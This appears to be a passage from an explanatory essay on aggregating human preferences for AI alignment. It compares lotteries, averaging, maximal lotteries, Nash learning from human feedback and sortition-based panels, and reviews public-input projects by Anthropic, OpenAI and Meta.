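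A developer could maximise total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum, instead of using a lottery to spread influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this harm-bounded alignment. Averaging gives the first answer to both of Mira and Joel's questions, which leaves Joel with a welfare of 0. If Joel's minimum is 0.5, the system can give the first answer to question 1 only 75 per cent of the time. This lowers Mira's welfare from 1.75 to 1.125 and the total from 1.75 to 1.625. In general, guaranteeing a minimum works like averaging with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below it.

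A floor of zero ensures that nobody does worse than under a coin toss. The researchers tried three floors on the chatbot data, and average welfare fell further as they raised the floor towards zero. The loss came from protecting a few annotators, which meant moving the system away from what nearly everyone else preferred. These annotators are hard to identify exactly. When the researchers split each annotator's choices in half, estimates of how much one person's participation affected another correlated at only 0.39 between the halves.

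The developer could also set each person's floor at what that person would expect from the lottery. Nobody would then expect to do worse than under the lottery, and total welfare would be at least as high. But the developer would again need to know how strongly people feel, and people would have a reason to exaggerate.

### What equal averages hide

A single draw and repeated draws can carry very different risks even when they have the same average effect. Suppose that 1 per cent of stakeholders are extremists who would use any power they got to do harm, and that the system will make 10,000 decisions. Extremists control 100 decisions on average under either procedure. With a single draw, there is a 1 per cent chance that an extremist controls all 10,000. With a fresh draw for each decision, extremists almost certainly control between 60 and 140.

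If each decision does only limited harm that others can repair, fresh draws are safer because no extremist controls the whole system. But suppose 500 of the decisions are irreversible, and one bad choice among them would be a disaster. With fresh draws, the chance that an extremist makes at least one of these choices is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single draw. A single model that followed the extremists 1 per cent of the time on each of these decisions would be as dangerous as fresh draws.

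Fresh draws can also produce combinations that nobody wants. Suppose a system must decide whether to encrypt a company's records and whether to store the key. Sixty people want it to do both and 40 want it to do neither. A single draw for both decisions always gives one group what it wants. With separate draws, there is a 24 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the system encrypts the records without storing the key, so nobody can read them.

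The equivalence proof misses this because it adds up the benefits from each question separately. That may be reasonable for unrelated questions from different users, but not for an AI agent carrying out a long task. One remedy is to draw once at the start of each task and use the result throughout.

### Sampling or taking the likeliest answer

A model trained to reproduce a lottery does so only if it samples its answers. If 60 per cent of people want one answer and 40 per cent want another, the model should give the second answer 40 per cent of the time. If the developer sets it to always give its most likely answer, the lottery becomes majority rule and the 60 per cent get their way every time. With more than two answers, it becomes plurality rule, so A would win the running example with 45 per cent of the first choices.

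Less extreme settings have a similar effect. Developers often adjust a model's "temperature", which controls how strongly it favours likely answers. A temperature of 0.5 turns a 60/40 split into about 69/31, and a temperature of 0.1 turns it into about 98/2. Another common setting discards the least likely options once the others account for 90 per cent of the probability. Between two answers, this would remove the 1 per cent of extremists, along with any other minority below 10 per cent. These figures apply if the model chooses a whole answer at once. Language models choose piece by piece, so the effect on whole answers can differ.

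Preference training may already have exaggerated the majority's share of a model's answers. In the extreme case, a model trained only to maximise its score always gives the majority's answer, even if only 51 per cent of labellers prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this loss of minority views "preference collapse".

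Standard RLHF penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, which counteracts this but also carries over that behaviour's biases. Suppose the earlier model gave the first answer 80 per cent of the time and labellers prefer it 60 to 40. Even if training applies their preference at exactly its measured strength, it multiplies the earlier odds of 4 to 1 by 1.5, to 6 to 1, so the new model gives the first answer about 86 per cent of the time.

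Xiao and colleagues replace this penalty with a reward for varied answers. In theory, a 60/40 split among labellers then produces a 60/40 split in the model's answers. They tested a version of the method on two small language models and measured how far each model's answers diverged from the preferences in the reward model, with zero being a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, so more than half of it remained in both models.

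### Reproducing the spread of opinion

Other researchers pursue the same goal but call it distributional pluralism rather than a lottery. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that if 70 per cent of the population holds an opinion, the model should express it 70 per cent of the time. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many papers measure how far models fall short of this but few try to train models to achieve it.

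In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the combined weight of the reward models that score the first answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward model. For each request, the system can draw one of these language models at random, according to the weights.

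The lottery therefore chooses among artificial points of view, which may not belong to any real person. The training data do not record who made which comparison, and many different populations could have produced the same results.

A small set of reward models can come fairly close to the annotators' views. The proof uses a lottery in which k annotators are drawn at random and each one's point of view gets a weight of 1/k. The average squared error is then at most 1/(4k). With 25 annotators this is 0.01, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, so Halpern and colleagues build theirs step by step. They train one reward model, measure where it differs from the annotators, train the next to correct those differences, and adjust the weights.

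They tested this on four datasets of comparisons between AI-written texts. Two to four reward models were enough to match the annotators' split more closely than any single model that always sides with the majority, and improvements levelled off at about six models. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because a single model that sampled its answers could also reflect a split.

Halpern and colleagues also consider the risk that one of the reward models encodes extreme views. They define an outlier as a reward model that disagrees with annotators much more often than necessary, and prove that removing outliers need not greatly reduce calibration. The guarantee is weak when annotators often disagree with each other. It also depends on how often a reward model disagrees with annotators, not on how much harm would follow. A reward model that matched most people's judgments on 499 questions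 but favoured a disastrous answer on the 500th would easily avoid removal.

For highly contested or sensitive questions, they suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than sampling an opinion.

Even perfect pairwise calibration would not guarantee a random dictatorship, because pooled comparisons do not reveal everyone's first choice. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* works out which shares of first choices are consistent with the comparisons. Its method then guarantees each option at least some fraction of its supporters' share and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

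*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can also reproduce the overall split while misrepresenting the groups within it. Suppose a population has equal numbers of younger and older people, and an answer is favoured by 80 per cent of the younger people and 20 per cent of the older ones. A model that gives the answer half the time matches the population as a whole. It would still match if it reversed the two groups' views when users mentioned their age, giving the answer to 20 per cent of the younger users and 80 per cent of the older ones.

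## Lotteries computed from majority votes

Pooled comparisons show how many people prefer each option to each of the others, though they do not reveal everyone's first choice. An organiser can compute a maximal lottery from these counts alone. Germain Kreweras proposed the rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn worked it out in more detail in 1984.

### A game on the table of margins

The majority margin of one option over another is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. In a game based on these margins, two players each secretly name an option, and the player whose option loses the head-to-head vote gives the other one point for each vote in the margin. Either player may choose at random, with any probabilities. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that ensures a player doesn't lose points on average, whatever the opponent does.

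Such a lottery always exists. The two players are in identical positions, so neither can have an advantage, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees each of them a way of playing that at least breaks even. A computer can find the probabilities quickly by linear programming.

These are the margins in the running example, leaving out people who are indifferent between the two options:

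| Margin of | over A | over B | over C | over K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +10 | +25 | −10 |
| B | −10 | – | +15 | −30 |
| C | −25 | −15 | – | −60 |
| K | +10 | +30 | +60 | – |

A player who names K beats any opponent who names something else, so the maximal lottery chooses K with probability 1.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that the rule leaves something to chance only when there is no Condorcet winner. They cite evidence that most political elections have one. In simulations with 15 voters who preferred nearby options, a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three options and 59 per cent of the time with 50. Random dictatorship, by contrast, leaves almost every election to chance.

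### When majorities form a cycle

Suppose instead that there is no K. Of 100 people, 25 rank the options A, B, C, 40 rank them B, C, A, and 35 rank them C, A, B. Then 60 people prefer A to B (a margin of 20), 65 prefer B to C (a margin of 30), and 75 prefer C to A (a margin of 50), so every option loses to another.

In a three-way cycle like this, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The maximal lottery therefore gives A a probability of 0.3, B 0.5 and C 0.2. B gets the highest probability because the only option that beats it, A, loses heavily to C.

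To check that nothing beats this lottery, suppose the opponent always names the same option:

| Opponent names | When the lottery picks A | When it picks B | When it picks C | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 × −20 = −10 | 0.2 × 50 = +10 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 × 20 = +6 | 0 | 0.2 × −30 = −6 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 × −50 = −15 | 0.5 × 30 = +15 | 0 | 0 |

Each option has an average margin of zero against this lottery, so any mix of the options does too, and no other lottery can beat it on average. Random dictatorship chooses A with probability 0.25, B with probability 0.40 and C with probability 0.35, and an opponent who always named B would beat it by 5.5 votes on average.

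Idealised preference training gives a third result. C wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with a randomly chosen rival, B wins 52.5 and A wins 42.5. A developer who optimised strongly for high scores would get C every time, although 65 people prefer B to C. Choosing C may still be reasonable. If everyone values their second choice at half their first, C gives an average benefit of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for random dictatorship and 0.50 for the maximal lottery.

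### The only rule with two kinds of consistency

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies two conditions. The first, population-consistency, requires that if two separate groups of voters would each choose a certain lottery, the combined group can choose it too.

The second, composition-consistency, concerns variants of the same option. Suppose C comes in two wordings, C1 and C2, which everyone ranks next to each other, and 60 of the 100 people prefer C1. The extra wording should not change the chances of A or B, and C1 and C2 should split C's probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. Under a maximal lottery, C1 gets all of C's 20 per cent, because a majority prefers it to C2.

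Random dictatorship meets the first condition but not the second. It keeps the chances of A and B the same, but only the 35 people who rank C first decide how to divide C's share. If all 35 prefer C2, it gets the whole 35 per cent, even though C1 would win 60 per cent of the time in a draw between just the two wordings.

No deterministic rule can satisfy both conditions. The theorem also assumes, among other things, that ties are rare and that a negligible group of voters can do no more than break them. The original proof represented an electorate only by the share of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) proves the result for a finite number of voters, but still requires an infinite supply of possible options. With a finite supply of at least five options, other rules can also satisfy both conditions, though the lotteries they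 choose are always approximately maximal.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a 2020 proof that, under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, only the maximal lottery rule satisfies the conditions of Arrow's theorem, adapted to allow for chance.

Variants matter for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. A maximal lottery's protection against variants covers only options that everyone ranks next to each other. Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy of an option can change the lottery, however little the copy differs from the original.

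### What the rule gives up

A maximal lottery never selects an option when everyone prefers some other option. By Gibbard's first corollary, it therefore cannot be strategyproof.

In this cycle, a person can gain by reporting a false ranking. If one of the 25 people who rank A, B, C reports B, A, C instead, A's margin over B falls from 20 to 18 and the other margins stay the same. The chances become A 30.6 per cent, B 51.0 and C 18.4. Surprisingly, A's chance rises because this person ranked it lower. Their last choice is now less likely and both of the others are more likely, so they gain however strongly they prefer one option to another.

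Brandl and colleagues note that nobody can manipulate the rule when there is a strict Condorcet winner. This result covers only lies that would benefit a person however strong or weak their preferences are. In a very close vote, someone who cares little for the Condorcet winner may still raise their expected benefit by lying to help create a cycle.

A group of voters can change the outcome more than a single voter can. In the running example, K's narrowest margin is 10 votes, so no single ballot can dislodge it. But if all 45 supporters of A agree to rank B second and K third, B beats K by 60 votes, K still beats A by 10, and A beats B by 10. The maximal lottery then gives A a 75 per cent chance and B and K 12.5 per cent each. This raises the expected benefit of A's supporters from 0.8 to 0.85, but lowers the average across all 100 people from 0.8 to 0.48.

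The rule can also shut out a minority permanently. With two options it is majority rule, so if the same 55 people outvote the same 45 on a thousand questions, the 45 lose every time. Drawing a new person at random for each question would give them about 450 wins. A plurality can also shut out everyone else. If the running example had no K, A would beat both B and C and win with certainty, and the 55 people outside the plurality would get nothing.

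Small changes in who votes can have large effects on the lottery. Replacing nine of the people who rank A, B, C in the cycle with people who rank B, C, A changes the lottery to A 30 per cent, B 68 per cent and C 2 per cent. Replacing two more makes B win outright. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds the same sensitivity when the rule ranks AI models using the votes of people with different first languages. It proposes a version of the rule that chooses the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible populations.

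### The case against standard preference training

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that developers should replace RLHF with methods that produce maximal lotteries. In its main example, five people choose a colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the majority's favourite. Across the five rankings, however, red wins seven pairwise comparisons, blue six and green two, so idealised RLHF gives red the highest score.

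Green, which is nobody's favourite, causes the reversal. With only red and blue on the list, blue wins three votes to two and RLHF would select it. The paper's objection is that an irrelevant option should not decide between two others. A maximal lottery chooses blue whether or not green is on the list.

A utilitarian might defend red, since nobody ranks it last. If the three people who prefer blue value red more than a third as much as blue, red produces more total benefit. RLHF favours red here for the same reason it favours K in the running example. The criticism also depends on how developers prepare the data. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before training. The fitted scores then rank options by how many majority contests they win, so blue would come first.

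### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can train a language model towards a maximal lottery using Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. This method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which predicts how likely a person is to prefer one answer to another. The developer then looks for a language model whose answers people prefer as often as possible to those of its strongest opponent. In practice, the model often trains against versions of itself.

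This is the same game as before, with win rates in place of margins. The margin in percentage points is twice the win rate minus 100, so the best strategy is the same on either scale. For example, if 60 per cent of people prefer one answer, its margin is 20 points. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solution is a maximal lottery, provided indifferent people are equally likely to pick either answer.

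A trained model only approximates this solution. The preference model may be inaccurate, and training may stop before it reaches the solution. The usual penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour also changes the game being solved.

The researchers tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that had learned only to predict text. In one prompt, they asked the model for its favourite colour. They invented populations with fixed preferences and generated 2,048 comparisons from each. They trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method from the same family as Nash learning.

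| Simulated population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The five people above, three colours | red almost always | blue almost always |
| The same people, without green | blue almost always | blue almost always |
| Three people whose preferences form an even cycle | one arbitrary colour (green) every time | each colour about a third of the time |

The results match the theory, but the test was easy. There were at most three possible answers, neither method included a penalty for drifting, and the self-play method took the voters' preferences directly from the data instead of learning to predict them. The researchers also forced a tenth of each self-play training batch to contain equal numbers of the three colours.

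The paper describes two earlier studies that used real text. Both trained models to write summaries, using human judgments of summaries as data, and found that methods in the Nash learning family outperformed versions of RLHF. The judge in those comparisons was another language model.

### How much welfare each method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the two methods by their distortion. Each option gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1. People follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number η, which measures how consistently they choose what they prefer. The bounds assume unlimited comparisons and use the quantity

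D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large.

| Setting | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift from the earlier model | exactly D | more than D with three or more options, and at most D²; at least about η when η is large |
| Limited drift, the two answers in each pair drawn independently | at most D | can grow exponentially with η |
| Limited drift, the two answers drawn together | at most D | no upper limit |

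When drift is limited, the benchmark is the best result any model could achieve within the same limit. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

If people pick the worst possible answer over the best in 1 per cent of comparisons between the two, η is about 4.6 and D is 2.34. Nash learning then guarantees at least 43 per cent of the best possible welfare. Without a limit on drift, RLHF's guarantee is lower, but still at least 18 per cent.

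At the Nash learning solution, the model wins at least half of its comparisons against any permitted rival, including the one with the highest welfare. Win rates reflect benefits imperfectly because the Bradley–Terry curve is steep near zero and flattens out for large differences. D is the ratio of the curve's slope at zero to its average slope between 0 and 1. A rival that ties or loses can therefore produce at most D times as much welfare as the model.

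No method can guarantee less than D when there are many options and each person makes only one comparison. Suppose about 19 per cent of people value one special option at 1 and the other options at 0, while everyone else values the special option at 0 and the others at 0.1. With η at 4.6, every pair of options splits the votes almost evenly, so the special option cannot be identified from the votes, even though its average benefit is 2.3 times that of any other. With two or more comparisons per person, the same limit applies to any rule that gives an option that loses to all the others no more than an equal share of the probability.

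RLHF does much worse when the model can't move far from the earlier model, because it can learn mostly from comparisons with answers the model will rarely give. Suppose nearly all the training pairs include an answer, c, that the earlier model almost never gives. The fitted scores for two other answers, a and b, then depend on how each fares against c. A tiny group that strongly favours b can give it the higher score even if a is far better on average. The model cannot move far enough to give c often, so it picks b. This example requires training pairs that differ greatly from the model's usual answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the pairs come from the model itself.

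These guarantees depend on people choosing inconsistently. Someone who only slightly prefers an answer will often pick the other one, so the votes carry some information about how strongly people feel. As people become more consistent, that information disappears and D grows without limit.

### An option wins, and no person does

After a random dictatorship, an organiser who is asked whose values the system follows can name a person. A maximal lottery draws an option, so the organiser can only name the option and report the votes. In the running example, the votes explain the result well because a majority prefers K to every other option. The explanation is weaker in the cycle. If the draw produces A, the organiser can say that 60 people prefer A to B but must admit that 75 prefer C to A.

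Drawing an option protects against a cruel individual much better than drawing a person does. If 99 of 100 people rank the cruel person's specification last, it loses every majority vote and cannot be drawn. Drawing an option does not protect against a cruel majority. It also gives more power to the people who write the list of options, because participants can rank only what is on the list, while an organiser who draws a person can ask what that person wants.

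If the lottery's options are complete value specifications, the system ends up with one that somebody wrote as a whole. Nash learning instead compares individual answers. Different majorities may prevail on different questions, so the trained model's overall behaviour may not match the values of anyone who voted.

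## Drawing a panel whose preferences train the model

The result of any rule for combining votes depends on who votes. A developer can draw a group of people by lot and train the model on their preferences, instead of relying on whichever annotators are easiest to recruit. A panel can contain many of the views in a population, and no member decides alone.

A panel can also find compromises that a single winner would miss. Suppose the organiser randomly draws ten of the 100 stakeholders in the running example and averages their honest preferences. K gives the ten a total benefit of 8, so another specification needs at least eight supporters among them to match it. K therefore wins outright about 97.5 per cent of the time, whereas random dictatorship never selects it.

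### From invitations to a panel

The method comes from citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public, chosen by lot, meet to consider a policy question. Two such assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) describe the usual procedure in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*. Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, then draw the panel by lot from the pool of those who accept.

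Some groups, such as university graduates, are more likely than others to accept an invitation to join a panel. Organisers correct for this with quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of panel members with each of several traits. A panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women.

Quotas also protect small groups from being left out by chance. A plain draw of ten from the 100 stakeholders leaves out all 20 supporters of C about 9.5 per cent of the time. The first person drawn has an 80 in 100 chance of not supporting C. If they don't, the second has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on, and the ten fractions multiply to about 0.095. A quota of two supporters of C would make this impossible.

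Drawing more people reduces the effect of chance on the panel's makeup, but it doesn't correct for differences in who volunteers. A panel of 100 from a large population with the same split would leave out C's supporters less than once in a billion draws. But if supporters of A accept invitations twice as often as everyone else, they make up 62 per cent of the pool instead of 45, and a larger panel will tend to match that skewed pool more closely.

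Organisers rarely know what volunteers think about AI, and a quota on stated opinions would give volunteers a reason to misreport theirs. Most quotas therefore cover traits such as age, gender and education. These quotas protect supporters of C only to the extent that views on C correlate with those traits.

### Choosing among the panels that fit

Quotas usually make people's chances of selection unequal. Suppose a pool contains 15 graduates and five non-graduates, and two of the panel's four members must be non-graduates. Each graduate then has a 13 per cent chance of selection and each non-graduate a 40 per cent chance. No method of drawing can change this, but when several quotas overlap, some methods give people much more equal chances than others.

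An older algorithm called LEGACY picks people one at a time and tries to avoid choices that would make the quotas impossible to meet later. Flanigan and colleagues tested it on data from ten real assemblies. One assembly drew 110 people from a pool of 1,727, so the average chance of selection was 6.4 per cent, but LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03 per cent.

Their alternative, LEXIMIN, assigns probabilities to a set of complete panels and then draws one. It sets the probabilities so that the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer is as high as possible. Without reducing that chance, it then makes the second-lowest as high as possible, and so on. In the pool of 1,727, the lowest chance rose to 2.6 per cent. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 per cent of what equal chances would have given.

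There are far too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few and repeatedly adds the one that would most improve fairness, until no addition would help. The finished lottery therefore contains only a small fraction of the panels that meet the quotas.

In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose making the draw as random as possible. Their algorithm, MaxEntropy, gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being drawn. An organiser could get the same result by drawing names at random, checking them against the quotas and starting again until a panel passed, but this would take far too long. MaxEntropy speeds this up enough that it found a panel in 78 of 86 real cases.

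A small example shows how the two methods differ. Ten people volunteer: four younger women, four older men, one older woman and one younger man. The panel must have one man and one woman, one of them younger and the other older. Of the 17 possible panels, 16 pair a younger woman with an older man, and one pairs the older woman with the younger man.

| Method | Chance for each younger woman and each older man | Chance for the older woman and the younger man |
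|---|---|---|
| MaxEntropy | 23.5% | 5.9% |
| LEXIMIN | 20% | 20% |

LEXIMIN gives everyone an equal chance of selection here, and it can do so with only five panels, each with a probability of 20 per cent. Each younger woman could then serve with only one particular older man. A third method, FairMaxEntropy, keeps each person's chance of selection the same as under LEXIMIN but spreads the probability over as many panels as possible. In this example, the 16 similar panels would each get 5 per cent and the remaining panel 20 per cent.

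The number of panels in the lottery affects how well it represents traits that have no quota. De Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas for one category at a time, such as age, and calculated how often each algorithm would still meet the removed quotas by chance. In many cases, none of the panels in the usual version of LEXIMIN's lottery met them. The more random methods generally did better, even when they gave each person the same chance of selection as LEXIMIN did.

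This test is relevant to AI because panels will usually have no quotas for the opinions that matter most. But MaxEntropy leaves some volunteers with very little chance of selection. In the 47 cases where the researchers could compare the algorithms, the lowest chance given to any volunteer had a median of 0.8 per cent under MaxEntropy and 5.2 per cent under LEXIMIN. FairMaxEntropy avoids much of this trade-off, but it requires more computation and worked with LEXIMIN's selection chances in only 48 of the 86 cases.

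A balanced panel can become unbalanced if some members don't turn up. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, give a method for selecting a panel that should stay close to its quotas after some members leave, while keeping everyone's chance of selection within limits the organiser sets. They found that preparing for a worse pattern of dropouts than occurs tends to do more harm than preparing too little. Annotators who abandon a long labelling task would create the same problem.

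### Training a model on a panel

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used LEXIMIN to choose whose comparisons a language model should learn from. They call the method Democratic Preference Optimization.

The data came from PRISM, a public dataset in which people talked to chatbots and scored the answers. It also records participants' demographic details, which few such datasets do. The researchers paired answers that had received different scores, which gave them 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people.

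The researchers wanted a panel that resembled the US adult population in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each group's share of the panel had to be within 10 per cent of its share of the population, so a group that made up 20 per cent of Americans could make up 18 to 22 per cent of the panel. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members. Only 56 of the people drawn were in the United States, because the researchers used PRISM's international participants to enlarge the pool.

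They then trained Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using DPO. For each size, they compared an untrained "base" model with four others:

- Full PRISM learned from all the comparisons.
- US-Rep learned from 9,541 comparisons by 230 people, a subset that PRISM itself marks as representative of the United States.
- Hard Panel learned from 5,737 comparisons by the 145 people drawn.
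- Soft Panel learned from all the comparisons, with each person weighted by their chance of being drawn.

The researchers judged the models against a 75-clause constitution that came from an earlier experiment with about 1,000 Americans. GPT-5.2, a model made by OpenAI, wrote 40 questions for each clause, or 3,000 in total. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question by how well they fitted the clause. It did this five times per question, with the answers in a different order each time, and so produced 15,000 rankings. If a model scores 4 for coming first and 0 for coming last, the 8-billion-parameter models had these averages:

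| Training | People | Comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| Base model | – | – | 1.49 |

The researchers combined the rankings in six ways: Borda, Copeland, Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce, Kemeny–Young and Mallows. All six put the models in this order at all three sizes, so the result does not depend on the choice of method, though all six started from the same judge's rankings.

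In head-to-head comparisons, Hard Panel beat Full PRISM 61.8 per cent of the time and beat US-Rep 57.6 per cent. Soft Panel beat Full PRISM only 52 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be a tie.

Sana and colleagues report that the benefits of panels grew with model size. Soft Panel's lead over Full PRISM rose from 0.038 points in the smallest model to 0.076 in the largest, and Hard Panel's lead over US-Rep rose from 0.16 to 0.34. But Hard Panel's lead over Full PRISM rose from 0.49 points in the smallest model to 0.56 in the middle one, then fell to 0.53 in the largest. The largest model also came from a different Llama release than the other two, so size was not the only difference between them.

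### Weighting people by their chance of selection

Hard Panel and Soft Panel have the same training objective on average. Let L_i be the model's average loss on person i's comparisons, a number that is lower when the model fits that person's choices better. If the organiser draws a panel S of k people, the Hard Panel loss is the average over its members:

(1/k) Σ_{i in S} L_i.

Person i adds L_i/k to this sum if they are on the panel and nothing if they are not. If their chance of selection is π_i, they add π_i L_i/k on average. The average loss over all possible panels is therefore

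(1/k) Σ_i π_i L_i,

where the sum now covers everyone in the pool. The chances add up to k because every panel has k members, so this is a weighted average of everyone's loss, with weights π_i/k. Soft Panel minimises exactly this quantity. In the pool of 15 graduates and five non-graduates, it would give each non-graduate three times the weight of a graduate.

In Soft Panel, the developer calculates each person's chance of selection and weights their preferences by it instead of drawing a panel, much as a polling company gives extra weight to groups that rarely answer surveys. This keeps all the data and removes the risk of drawing a panel that is unrepresentative by chance.

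The two methods can still produce very different models, because the proof concerns the loss of a single model, while each panel would train a model of its own. The difference is greatest with a panel of one. If everyone is equally likely to be drawn, Hard Panel is random dictatorship and selects A, B or C in the running example, while Soft Panel is ordinary preference training with equal weight for each person and favours K. The difference shrinks as panels get larger and more alike.

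### How far the results support using a panel

Something other than how representative its members were probably explains most of Hard Panel's lead over Full PRISM. Soft Panel gives the demographic groups the same influence on average as Hard Panel does, but its lead over Full PRISM was only about a seventh as large.

Repetition may explain why the Hard Panel model scored highest. Sana and colleagues gave every model the same number of training updates, which meant about two passes through the full dataset, 12 through the US-Rep data and 20 through the Hard Panel data. Scores rose with the number of passes. The researchers partly addressed this by retraining the Hard Panel and US-Rep models with fewer updates, so that their parameters changed by about as much as those of the other models. The order stayed the same, and Hard Panel's lead over US-Rep fell only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.32. But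 the retrained Hard Panel model still saw its data about 12 times. A better control would be a model trained in the same way on data from 145 people drawn without quotas, which the experiment did not include.

The small difference between Soft Panel and Full PRISM may also come from how they weight people. Soft Panel weights people by their chance of selection, however many comparisons they made, while Full PRISM counts every comparison equally, so people who made more comparisons have more influence.

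The effect of chance is harder to assess, because the main experiments used only one panel. The paper's margins of error come from resampling the judge's rankings, so they do not show how much the results would vary with a different panel, which could be considerable. If a population splits 55 to 45 on a question, the majority of a random panel of 145 will hold the minority view about 11 per cent of the time. Quotas would reduce this only if people's answers were related to the traits the quotas cover. Sana and colleagues suggest averaging over several panels, which would reduce the effect of chance.

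The test may also have favoured agreement, because the researchers who compiled the constitution kept only principles that were popular across different groups of voters. A model can therefore score well without representing people fairly on the questions that divide them, which are where the choice of panel matters. GPT-5.2, the judge, was mostly consistent when it repeated its rankings, but people might have ranked the answers differently.

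### What developers have done with public input

The test constitution came from a project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults for rules that a chatbot should follow. A survey company helped them recruit a sample that matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

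Participants voted on at least 30 statements and could then add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant or offensive, which left 275. For example, they excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because a model could not do that.

To choose among the rest, the researchers used voting patterns to divide the participants into two opinion groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. This method prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes most statements on which the groups disagree. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as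 Anthropic's own.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two performed about equally on tests of language and mathematics, but the public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. Its answers to political questions matched those of every American political group less closely than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this is because its principles favoured impartiality, which led it to decline to answer more often.

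Both were research models, but Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, the company replaced that list of principles with its current constitution (Fortune, 2026).

For its survey on the Model Spec, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English from 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. Their rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of a model applying the existing Spec. Most disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

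OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes, partly with AI models. Its staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The process still lets public input influence deployed models fairly directly, because OpenAI uses the Spec as a framework for training and evaluation.

Meta has put more emphasis on discussion. In October 2023, it worked with Stanford University on a forum about how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). The forum used Deliberative Polling, in which organisers survey a sample of the public before and after its members discuss the subject in small groups. A second forum a year later considered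 how AI agents should interact with users.

Meta says it uses the findings to inform product and policy decisions, which leaves open whether any finding changed a model. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how best to bring democratic input into its system. *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and other companies have since taken part in a joint forum with 503 people from the United States and India.

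| Project | Participants | What they did | Reported effect on deployed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | proposed rules and voted on them | one principle added for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's survey | about 1,000 people in 19 countries | ranked answers individually | some changes to the Model Spec |
| Meta's 2023 forum | 1,545 people in four countries | discussed the issues and answered surveys | findings passed to product and policy teams |

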